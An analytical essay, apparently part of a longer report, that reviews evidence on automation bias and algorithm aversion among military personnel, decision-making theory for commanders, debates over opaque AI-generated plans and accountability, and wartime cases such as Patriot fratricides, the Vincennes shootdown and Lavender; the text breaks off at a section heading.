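The most detailed evidence comes from a task that researchers first gave to the general public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each as friendly or hostile, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from what they were told was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

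In a 2022 survey, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more understand its limits. But a changed answer could be either a correction or a new mistake, so these rates don't show who relied on AI the right amount. Few people had used a modern chatbot in 2022, so the survey is also weak evidence of how the public would respond today.

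Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. To measure the two biases, they used only the five easier pictures in each set, for which participants could check the advice against a guide.

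| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds where that advice was wrong (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The first two rows show the same mistakes as a share of different totals. The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times in 516 rounds, or 3.9 percent. But the advice was right in about half of those rounds, so they could make this mistake only in the other 258 or so, which gives a rate of 7.8 percent. That is close to the modelled rate of 8.3 percent, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The same calculation for the civilians gives 143 out of about 796, or 18 percent.

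The modelled rates are therefore the better guide to how often wrong advice misled people. By either measure, the cadets followed it less than half as often as the civilians. The margins of error around the modelled rates do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### The 44 percent figure

The third row's figure of almost half probably overstates how often cadets rejected good advice. The 236 cadets had 1,180 easy rounds in total, and an algorithm gave advice in about 44 percent of rounds, so about 519 easy rounds should have included advice. The analysis used 516, so Kahn and colleagues seem to have included nearly every easy round with AI advice, even when the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start. They counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer. A cadet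 who identified an aircraft correctly, saw that the algorithm agreed and kept the answer would therefore count as averse to algorithms.

The number of cases also suggests this. Kahn and colleagues counted 229 cases of aversion, about 89 percent of the roughly 258 rounds in which the advice was right. Cadets who got 77 percent of the practice pictures right probably did not disagree with correct advice that often.

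If the cadets did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, their first answers already matched the algorithm's in about 199 of the 258 rounds. They would then have rejected correct advice in about 30 of the other 59, or roughly half. This estimate depends heavily on their initial accuracy. The rejection rate would be about 25 percent if 85 percent of their first answers were right, and over 60 percent if 70 percent were right. So the cadets may well have been too stubborn, but we can't determine by how much from the published counts. The similar figure for civilians also doesn't show that the two groups were equally stubborn.

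### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped the cadets, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The biggest difficulty is that they surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and in between, chatbots became widespread and many people saw them make confident mistakes. On balance, the civilians agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets disagreed. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because the aircraft task needs no technical knowledge. But the task also depends on how much people trust an algorithm, which could easily have changed in those three years.

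The civilians may also have been guessing. They got only 52 percent of the practice pictures right, even without a time limit, when guessing would have scored about 50 percent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong advice, and this weakens the objection. But background in AI made no detectable difference either, which casts some doubt on the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets.

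Even if training explains the result, most soldiers have had less of it than the cadets. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*).

The cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). The description made little difference to how often the civilians switched. Overall switching is about twice as high in Kahn and colleagues' summary statistics, so the ratio between the cadets' two rates is more reliable than the rates themselves.

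The cadets switched almost as often on a human's advice (6.1 percent of rounds) as on an algorithm's (6.5 percent). The mistakes that the researchers call automation bias may therefore come from a general willingness to take advice.

### Approving strikes in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested a decision with much higher stakes. The researchers built a close replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The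 researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve any recommendation because it came from a computer. But the result compares two sources of advice, so it doesn't show how often participants made mistakes. Suppose they had approved 90 percent of the strikes a human recommended and 80 percent of those a machine recommended. The researchers would have found aversion to the machine, but if half of the machine's recommendations had been bad, participants would still have trusted it far too much.

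Lower approval is not necessarily a mistake either. A soldier who has worked with intelligence officers but knows little about the software may be right to hold the software to a higher standard, especially when a wrong approval could kill many civilians. We could call the result aversion in the strict sense only if we knew that the AI system was at least as reliable as the officers. Shereshevsky also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. In a war, officers may have to review many recommendations under pressure, which could change how carefully they consider each one.

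### What explanations do to trust

When the researchers gave participants more detailed information, the gap between the AI system and the human officers disappeared. According to the paper's abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features, which show the user what a recommendation is based on, reduced aversion and encouraged people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

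However, higher approval is an improvement only if the recommendations are good, since a persuasive explanation could also get a bad strike approved. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or take too much mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that get people to check the output themselves seem to work better.

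The content of an explanation therefore matters. If the relief force's software recommends course B because it "balances speed and risk", the staff can't check that claim. If the software instead lists what course B assumes, for example that minesweepers sail on the first day and that mines are only in the outer channel, the logistics and intelligence officers can each check a specific claim. If they find that an assumption is false and reject the recommendation, the explanation has worked, but a study that measures only whether explanations raise approval would count it as a failure.

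### Labels on a gunner's screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting friendly troops and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, an unknown person appeared with either a gun or a harmless object, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

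The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. The researchers had told the trainees that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led the trainees to ignore every label. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. In a longer report on the same experiments, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

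That confidence was not always justified. In one scene, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. With the clearer footage, the trainees made the right decision about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. These percentages assume that the published estimates are log-odds, as is usual for this kind of model. Correct labels could have prevented many mistakes in this scene but had no detectable effect on the overall results. The published model doesn't separate the effect of labels on the camera clips from their effect on the rifle clips, so it could have missed a benefit in one of them.

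The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. For correct labels in the clearer version of this scene, the best estimate of the effect was zero, but the margin of error ranged from lowering the odds of a correct decision by about a third to raising them by about half.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between the three military studies probably comes from how much participants could check. The cadets and the Australian trainees had the aircraft or the scene in front of them, so they had less need for advice. The Israeli personnel depended more on what the source told them, which would explain why they cared who the source was and why the gap disappeared once they had more information to judge for themselves.

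Rejecting a recommendation was also easier in the strike task than it would be in planning. A soldier who doubts a strike can often refuse it and wait for better information. The commander of the relief force can reject a machine-generated option but has to adopt some plan soon, because the garrison has food for only ten days. If the staff hasn't had time to develop alternatives, even a commander who distrusts the software may have to use its plan. Aversion to machine-recommended strikes is therefore weak evidence that commanders would reject machine-generated plans.

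The accuracy of the advice matters too. In the aircraft task, the algorithm was right only about half the time, so the best policy would have been to ignore it, although the participants couldn't have known that. People are likely to check less when a machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

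This is a concern for the tools in the Air Force's DASH experiments, where 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. An officer using such a tool would so rarely see an unviable plan that they might reasonably stop checking closely. The aircraft experiment probably understates this danger. But indiscriminate scepticism would be a poor remedy, because about 97 of every 100 plans rejected at random would be viable.

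### From short tasks to days of planning

The experiments are most relevant to the small factual claims inside a plan. An officer can check a ship's speed or a unit's position against a reliable source, a little like checking the shape of an aircraft's wing. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs caught wrong unit designations and movement times this way. The cadets seldom accepted wrong advice they could check, which is encouraging, but checking dozens of figures late at night is harder than checking five pictures.

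When officers choose a whole course of action, they have no guide to show which plan is correct, and they rarely find out how a rejected plan would have turned out. They therefore get less feedback on whether to trust the software more or less. If a plan fails, they may also not know whether the software, the staff or the enemy was responsible.

Officers can also accept only part of a plan. The relief force's staff might reject the software's sound route but keep its estimate of enemy strength, which was too low. They would then show both algorithm aversion and automation bias in one decision. An experiment that only lets people accept or refuse a whole recommendation would not detect this.

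Errors of omission are a bigger gap in the evidence. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft experiment could not measure them, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Omissions could do a lot of damage over several days of planning, since each step builds on the one before. For instance, a staff that didn't notice the missing risk assessment in the Army college's trial could have gone on to develop and compare courses of action without one.

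A staff that has days rather than seconds has more chances to find such mistakes, through wargaming and review by several specialists. But people can also become anchored to a plan they have worked on, as the War College officers who used Donovan may have been. Complexity may also increase over-reliance. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a 2026 clinical review, reports that automation bias in settings such as intensive care becomes more common as decisions become more complex. If the same is true in a headquarters, results from simple tasks will understate how much officers over-rely on machine recommendations in planning.

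The cadets and trainees also had little or no experience of command. A senior officer may spot a bad recommendation more quickly but reject a good one more confidently, and the West Point and Australian results can't show which effect is larger. Surveys of attitudes don't show this either. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes an experiment that varied nine attributes of military AI to see how they affected service members' willingness to work with it. But officers who say they would work with a machine may still overrule it when lives depend on the decision, or defer to it when they are tired and short of time.

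## What does a decisive commander add when options are cheap?

In planning, a decisive commander chooses what matters most, accepts the drawbacks of that choice, and ends the search for better options while there is still time to act. If the commander of the island relief force picks course B, they put saving ships ahead of arriving early and accept that the garrison will be close to its last day of food when the transports arrive. The staff has to stop improving courses A and C so that it can write the order.

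Software can write options in seconds, but a commander still has to set a clear priority and accept what has to be given up for it. The software also makes it harder to stop, because there is always another option to look at. Decisiveness is different from good judgement, since a commander can make these choices and still be wrong.

### Clausewitz on insight and determination

The Prussian general Clausewitz, in *On War*, estimated that uncertainty hides three-quarters of what a commander has to take into account. He thought two qualities help a commander act anyway. One is coup d'œil (French for "glance"), the ability to quickly see a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or find only after long study. The other is determination ("resolution" in the older English translation), the courage to act on that insight. He meant courage in the face of responsibility, since many people who are brave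 under fire, or very clever, still cannot make a hard decision.

On this account, determination matters only when the reasons for a choice are insufficient. If software could show that course B was better than the others in every respect, choosing it would take no determination. The commander needs determination when courses A, B and C each have a serious drawback that further analysis will not remove.

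Clausewitz also noticed that learning more can make a commander less certain. Reports arrive one at a time, and each may raise doubts about the plan without being enough to overturn it. A steady supply of new options could easily have the same effect. He added that some officers who were very determined in junior posts lost their determination after promotion, because they saw the dangers of a wrong decision more clearly and much around them was new. These are one experienced soldier's observations, but they suggest that senior commanders may be especially tempted to ask for one more option.

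### Experts who don't compare options

Much later, psychologists studied how experienced people decide under pressure. In research for the U.S. Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described a difficult incident, usually from the past year, and the researchers identified 156 points at which the officer in charge could have acted differently.

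The researchers had expected the officers to compare two options at a time, but they found signs of a comparison at fewer than 12 percent of the decision points. At over 80 percent, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and thought of a typical response. The officer then imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if a problem came up, and moved to another option only if the problem had no easy fix. Klein and colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, contrasted it with scoring every option against weighted criteria, as staffs do in the Army's decision matrix.

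The interviews have limits because people often can't explain accurately how they made a decision. These officers also rarely thought of themselves as choosing between options, so the researchers had to infer many of the alternatives. The interviewers first looked for signs of deliberate comparison, to avoid leading the officers towards the answer they gave. The study shows how experts decide, but doesn't test whether comparing options would have led to better results. The officers also made many of the decisions within minutes, whereas the relief force's staff has 24 hours.

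A commander who works this way has little use for 50 options, but could use a quick simulation of the one they are considering. White (2026), of the U.S. Army War College, says that the armed forces have already automated the recognition step. His examples include the F-35 fighter's software, which combines data from several sensors into one picture on the pilot's visor. That helps a pilot notice a threat, but Klein's officers also had to think of a response and imagine where it might fail.

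### Balanced plans that hide a choice

Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* that "AI makes balanced, defensible plans cheap and plentiful." He says that language models tend to produce plans with evenly weighted objectives, parallel lines of effort and long lists of tasks. Such a plan reads well and is easy to defend, and a staff may brief it before anyone has decided what to give up.

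Suppose the relief force has 12 escorts and three tasks that need six each: protecting a fast convoy, covering the minesweepers and guarding the reserve. A balanced plan that assigns four escorts to each task would fail at all three, although it looks fair and complete. The force can do any two properly, so the commander has to decide which one to drop.

Denzel argues that no amount of data will reveal this priority, because somebody with authority has to assert it. He seems mostly right, since the weights in a ranking depend on the same kind of value judgement. He is also partly right that better prompts won't solve the problem. A staff could ask a model for three lopsided plans, each abandoning a different task, which would probably be more useful than one balanced plan, but the commander would still have to choose among them.

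His own case doesn't fit the argument perfectly. The planners' headquarters handles military readiness, the alliance with Japan, policy and diplomacy at once, and they used language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to describe its purpose. Each tidy description worked only by making one role serve another. Because new descriptions took so little effort, the planners could produce several and examine where each failed. They then advised the commander to keep three separate roles and set priorities within each.

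This was a sensible way to use options that are easy to generate, and Denzel recommends that staffs present every machine-generated plan along with the points at which it fails. But the commander did not rank the three roles. If two of them need the same aircraft on the same day, someone will still have to decide which comes first. Committees have long produced balanced plans without AI, and this account comes from one participant and has no comparison group, so we don't know whether planners using AI avoid hard choices more often than planners without it.

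### When to stop looking

Simple arithmetic shows why a commander should stop early. Suppose each option's quality is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. On average, *n* options divide the scale into *n* + 1 equal gaps, and the best option is one gap below the top, so its expected quality is 100*n*/(*n* + 1).

| Options reviewed | Expected quality of the best | Time at one minute each |
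|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 3 minutes |
| 9 | 90 | 9 minutes |
| 19 | 95 | 19 minutes |
| 99 | 99 | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| 300 | 99.7 | 5 hours |

Two of the tools in the Air Force's second DASH experiment produced about 300 options per problem. Reviewing each one for a minute would take more than a fifth of the relief force's planning time, and the last 281 options would add less than five points. Ten officers could share the work and finish in half an hour, but nobody would see all the options.

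When to stop reviewing options depends on how much harm delay does. If each minute lowers a plan's value by half a point, because the enemy is laying mines or the units are losing time to prepare, a staff that fixes the number of options in advance should review 13. The best of these would have an expected quality of 92.9, or 86.4 after subtracting the 6.5 points lost to delay.

A commander can do better by setting a minimum quality instead of a fixed number of options to review. When the best option so far has quality *x*, one more option improves on it by an average of (100 − *x*)²/200 points. At *x* = 90 the average gain is exactly half a point, which only offsets the loss from a minute's delay, so there is no benefit in searching further. Taking the first option that scores at least 90 requires ten reviews on average and gives an expected quality of 95, or 90 after subtracting the points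 lost to delay. Klein's firefighters did something similar when they took the first option that seemed good enough. The commander would also need a deadline, because about 4 percent of such searches would still be going after 30 options.

Similar options help even less. Suppose the 300 options are three ideas with 100 variants each. The best of three ideas has an expected score of 75. If choosing the best variant of each idea adds five points, the expected score rises to 80, the same as for the best of four independent options, which the staff could produce in four minutes. So a commander who has seen several versions of the same landing should ask for a different approach before asking for more versions.

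The arithmetic rests on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that no option can be much better than the rest. If excellent plans are rare but far superior, a longer search can be worthwhile, as in the earlier example where 5 percent of options were excellent. The second is that a minute's review reveals an option's quality. Some plans look good because they leave out a constraint, as Donovan's at the War College left out limits on resources. A long list will contain more of these plans, and they'll tend to rank near the top because leaving out a constraint makes a plan look faster or cheaper.

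Software could of course review the 300 options and show the commander only ten, but that would risk the triage trap that Talbert describes.

### The case against trusting intuition

Stopping early is only wise if the commander can recognise a good option. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had reason to doubt that experienced people always can. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

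Kahneman later spent several years working with Klein on when to trust expert intuition. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, gives two main conditions. The environment must contain regular patterns, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn them. The person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition deserves trust. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under particular conditions.

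Kahneman and Klein group war with poker, as an uncertain activity in which good moves still reliably improve the chances of success. War therefore seems to fall short less on the first condition than on practice and feedback. An experienced fire officer has seen many fires and soon learns whether each decision worked, whereas few generals direct even one large campaign. Pfaff (2026) adds in *From Reliability to Fit* that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have worked for reasons its planners never understood. Exercises offer more practice, but the feedback depends on umpires who may be wrong.

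A commander can also be an expert at one part of a decision and a beginner at another. A relief force commander who has led several landings may be right to trust a feeling that the harbour defences look wrong. The same commander's feeling about whether an ally will still support the blockade in six months is much less reliable. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasting close to impossible. Operational plans usually involve both kinds of judgement.

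Recognition can also end the search too early. The first idea feels right, and the same person who had it then checks it. Kahneman and Klein note that people become too confident when weak evidence is repetitive and consistent. Similar machine-generated options could well have this effect, since each one that resembles the commander's idea would feel like confirmation.

Two authors suggest a quick safeguard called a premortem. The leader describes the plan, and everyone imagines that it has already ended in disaster and takes two minutes to write down why. The leader reads out a reason, and then the others do the same. This makes it easier for officers to voice doubts about a plan the commander favours. Both authors think the method has potential, but they don't report a test of it in a headquarters.

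Where intuition is unreliable, software isn't necessarily better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgements with those of formulas. The formulas were clearly better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with little difference in the other 65. But a good formula needs a known list of relevant factors, a measurable result, many similar past cases and conditions that don't change much. War often lacks these, for some of the same reasons that make intuition unreliable.

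The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose 861 patients from test scores, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighed the scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than their clinicians because they applied the same weights every time. A commander who sets the weights and lets software apply them might gain some of that consistency, at least for the parts of a plan that the staff can measure.

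### Plans that the commander can't follow

Some writers expect the roles to reverse, with software forming the strategy and commanders carrying it out. Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* reports an early version of this debate at an Army War College conference. One expert said a program might prove its plan was the best possible, but the proof could be too large for any person to check. Others asked whether an officer who can't understand a plan is in command of it. Even a perfect proof would depend on the software having the right facts and goals.

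Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, make a similar forecast for a different reason. They argue that machines are better at the thinking tasks of war, such as choosing routes and ranking targets, than at moving through mud or loading weapons, so software will direct teams of people, much as it already tells workers in Amazon's warehouses what to collect and where. Progress in AI since 2023 supports their claim about thinking tasks. But people set the purpose even in those warehouses, where Amazon's managers decided that speed and cost were what mattered.

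The most developed proposal is Hill and Blair's *Alien Oracles* (2025). They think people will find a machine's strategy harder to understand the more creative it is. Their example is General Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, in which he marched deep into enemy territory without a secure supply line. General Sherman expected disaster but followed orders, and the plan worked. They argue that a commander who rejects every baffling plan may lose to an enemy who doesn't. They also cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis, in which leaders slowed down because they kept questioning the AI's reasoning.

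Hill and Blair would base trust in AI recommendations on agreement between systems instead of on explanations. Artillery crews fire only when independent calculations of the same shot match. Similarly, a headquarters could wait to act until several independently built AI systems recommended similar plans. If the systems disagreed, the staff would look more closely.

This works only to the extent that the systems' mistakes are independent. If three systems each recommend a bad plan 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will do so at once in about 1 case in 1,000. If the mistakes all come from one false intelligence report, the figure could be close to 1 in 10. Language models tend to share errors even without a false report. An artillery calculation has a correct answer, which observers can check by watching where the shell lands. Pfaff makes a related distinction between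 puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, such as an enemy's intentions, which may have no right answer that anyone can verify in time.

The Vicksburg comparison is also weaker than it looks. Sherman didn't need to be convinced by the plan, because Grant understood it, had earned Sherman's trust and would answer for the result. Nobody in the headquarters would understand a machine's strategy that couldn't be explained. We also remember Vicksburg because it succeeded, and many other plans that looked reckless really were reckless.

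Wilcox and Metcalf, replying to Hill and Blair, say the argument assumes language models are suitable for operational planning, which may not be true in the near term. They also say the art of command depends on things like a commander's feel for the troops' morale. Their first objection will weaken as models improve. A more durable objection is that the rest of the force has to react to events while carrying out the plan against an enemy. If the minesweepers arrive late and nobody knows why the software scheduled them first, no one can tell whether to wait for them or go ahead.

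*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) raises a broader doubt, arguing that commercial AI does well partly because it operates among stable institutions, which war tends to lack. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, warns that an AI system that behaves unexpectedly can exceed the commander's intent. Wood's *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) notes that many bodies have opposed unexplainable AI in weapon systems, but this doesn't settle whether a commander may adopt an opaque plan.

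White proposes that commanders make more of their decisions in advance. When action is needed faster than people can decide, the software would act only if it reached a confidence level the commander had already set, with a high threshold in a tense crisis and a lower one when defending against an attack. He points to air defence systems such as Aegis and Iron Dome, which can already fire interceptors automatically.

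Setting a threshold for software to act means deciding how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If *H* is the harm from acting on a false alarm and *B* is the harm avoided by acting on a real threat, the software should act only when the probability of a real threat is above *H*/(*H* + *B*). If a false alarm could start a war and is 99 times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 99 percent. If losing a ship is nine times as bad as wasting interceptors, the threshold is 10 percent.

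This method needs accurate probabilities. Engineers can test a missile defence system against many similar targets, but no one can run the same campaign a thousand times to learn whether plans rated "90 percent confident" succeed nine times in ten. White says that predictive software increasingly attaches confidence levels to courses of action, but names no system that does. The commander also usually has time to decide in person when a plan takes days to prepare.

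### Does AI stop officers from learning to judge?

Several of these writers also worry about the next generation of commanders. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that coup d'œil develops through repeatedly practising independent judgement, so officers who routinely defer to software will never acquire it. Wilcox and Metcalf argue much the same about staff officers. The argument is plausible and fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since skill can't grow without practice.

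There is little evidence that reliance on AI is eroding officers' skills. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when they were demonstrably wrong. But this measures acceptance at one moment, not a loss of skill over time, and the West Point cadets followed wrong advice far less often. Pfaff says that reliance on AI can erode skills, citing a general book on AI and Nataliya Kosmyna's 2025 study of people who wrote essays with an AI assistant. Neither source followed officers through years of planning with and without such tools.

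AI could also give officers more practice. The groups using an AI umpire at the Army's staff college played more turns than the others, and each turn is another chance to make a decision and see a result. But officers would learn the wrong lessons if the umpire was consistently wrong. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century doctor who believed he could tell which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he infected the patients himself, by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between. An officer who trains against software that underestimates enemy missiles could become similarly confident in tactics that will fail.

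A colonel who planned by hand for 20 years may lose some speed by relying on software, but a lieutenant who has never compared courses of action without it may not know what a bad one looks like. The second problem seems more serious, and military schools have more control over it. White wants commanders to order random checks in which the staff must reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine-generated plan. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want academies to have officers record their reasoning and practise challenging the software. Wilcox and Metcalf would have planners stop using the software whenever they no longer understand their own plan. These measures require fairly few resources, but none of the three articles reports testing whether they preserve judgement.

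### Who answers for the plan?

Wilcox and Metcalf take the usual military position that a person will brief the plan and answer for its consequences, and that the commander remains responsible for carrying it out. A commander can't pass that responsibility to the software, which has no conscience and no career or liberty to lose. For the same reason, a machine can't show determination in Clausewitz's sense, however firmly worded its recommendations are.

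The formal answer leaves out some of the people who shaped the choice. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* says that designers build the system, commanders authorise its use and operators monitor it, and that it can become unclear who caused an outcome. It cites Pentagon directive 3000.09 as requiring human involvement, but the directive covers autonomous weapons and gives little guidance on who answers for a plan. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add that developers can build political and ethical choices into software where commanders won't see them. A fixed weight on civilian harm would be one example.

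It seems fair to hold commanders responsible for the priority they chose, the risk they knowingly accepted, and any plan they adopted without trying to understand it. It is harder to blame them for an assumption hidden in the software that no reasonable check would have found. Denzel warns that balanced plans make responsibility harder to assign, because when everything has priority, nobody can point to the decision that led to the failure. If a commander states openly what the plan gives up, it is easier to assign responsibility afterwards, and subordinates have a chance to object before the plan is carried out.

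Suppose relief under course B arrives a day late and the garrison runs out of food. An inquiry could reasonably ask the commander why a one-day margin seemed enough. If the software had removed course A before the commander saw it, the inquiry would also need to question whoever set the filter and the staff officers who didn't ask what it had removed.

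## What has happened when commanders used machine recommendations in war?

Most of the wartime evidence on machine recommendations is about choosing targets, a much narrower job than planning an operation. Targeting software might recommend which coastal battery the island relief force should strike and with which missile, but not whether to run for the harbour or clear the way first. The cases are still relevant to planning because officers acted on their systems' output when lives were at stake.

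### Patriot and friendly aircraft

Patriot, a U.S. Army air defence system, sorts radar tracks into aircraft and various kinds of missile, and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, its software classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew thought the missile was heading towards them and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The jet's identification signal had probably failed, the battery lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the airspace, and the software's criteria for this kind of missile were too broad.

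On April 2, a Patriot system misidentified a U.S. Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer told the crew to ready the launchers, but nobody gave an order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If that is right, only the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification. The crew in the F/A-18 case had no chance to reject one because of a setting chosen earlier.

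In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with dozens of Patriot batteries, so even a very rare mistake was likely to occur. Patriot engaged only about nine Iraqi missiles, and nearly one in five of its engagements was against a friendly aircraft. A system can therefore classify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends action.

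### What the Vincennes inquiry found

Writers often present the cruiser USS Vincennes as the opposite case, in which the system was right and the crew overrode it. On July 3, 1988, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, partly supports this account. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing steadily in its assigned air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

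But the crew did not reject a correct recommendation, because Aegis supplied an altitude and a code and never identified the aircraft as an airliner. The aircraft was labelled "unknown, assumed enemy", as unidentified aircraft leaving that airport usually were. An operator also seems to have picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still set to read signals from the airport. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later recommended improving the displays. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

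*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, says later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. That explanation fits the official findings better than algorithm aversion does. The crew expected an attack and misread good data as confirming one. Telling them to trust the machine more would have helped only if they had also read its data correctly.

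### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described it as software that used surveillance data to rate how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army approved its use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

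The Israeli military disputes this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides accept that a system exists, but they disagree about what it did and how carefully people checked its output. No outside body appears to have published an audit that could settle the disagreement.

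The 20-second figure is one officer's description of their own practice, so it is weak evidence of what was typical. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without empirical evidence, that human approval of AI targets is a rubber stamp. He, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found no automation bias in their experiment. But the experiment could not reproduce the pressure or the orders that officers faced in Gaza, so it does not refute the officers' account.

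If the account is accurate, the main problem may have been the commanders' policy rather than automation bias. A list of 37,000 names that is 90 percent right contains about 3,700 wrong ones, and checking that each target is a man would catch few of them. Commanders who knew the error rate and still approved such a brief check would have been deciding how many mistakes to accept. More sceptical analysts could not have prevented those mistakes without breaking the rules they worked under.

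Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets. The laws of war permit strikes on lawful targets but don't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or attack everything. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with a hypothetical AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Even if every target were lawful, the destruction could be far greater. He says this argument is theoretical and leaves open whether armies without such software would have destroyed much less.

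### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

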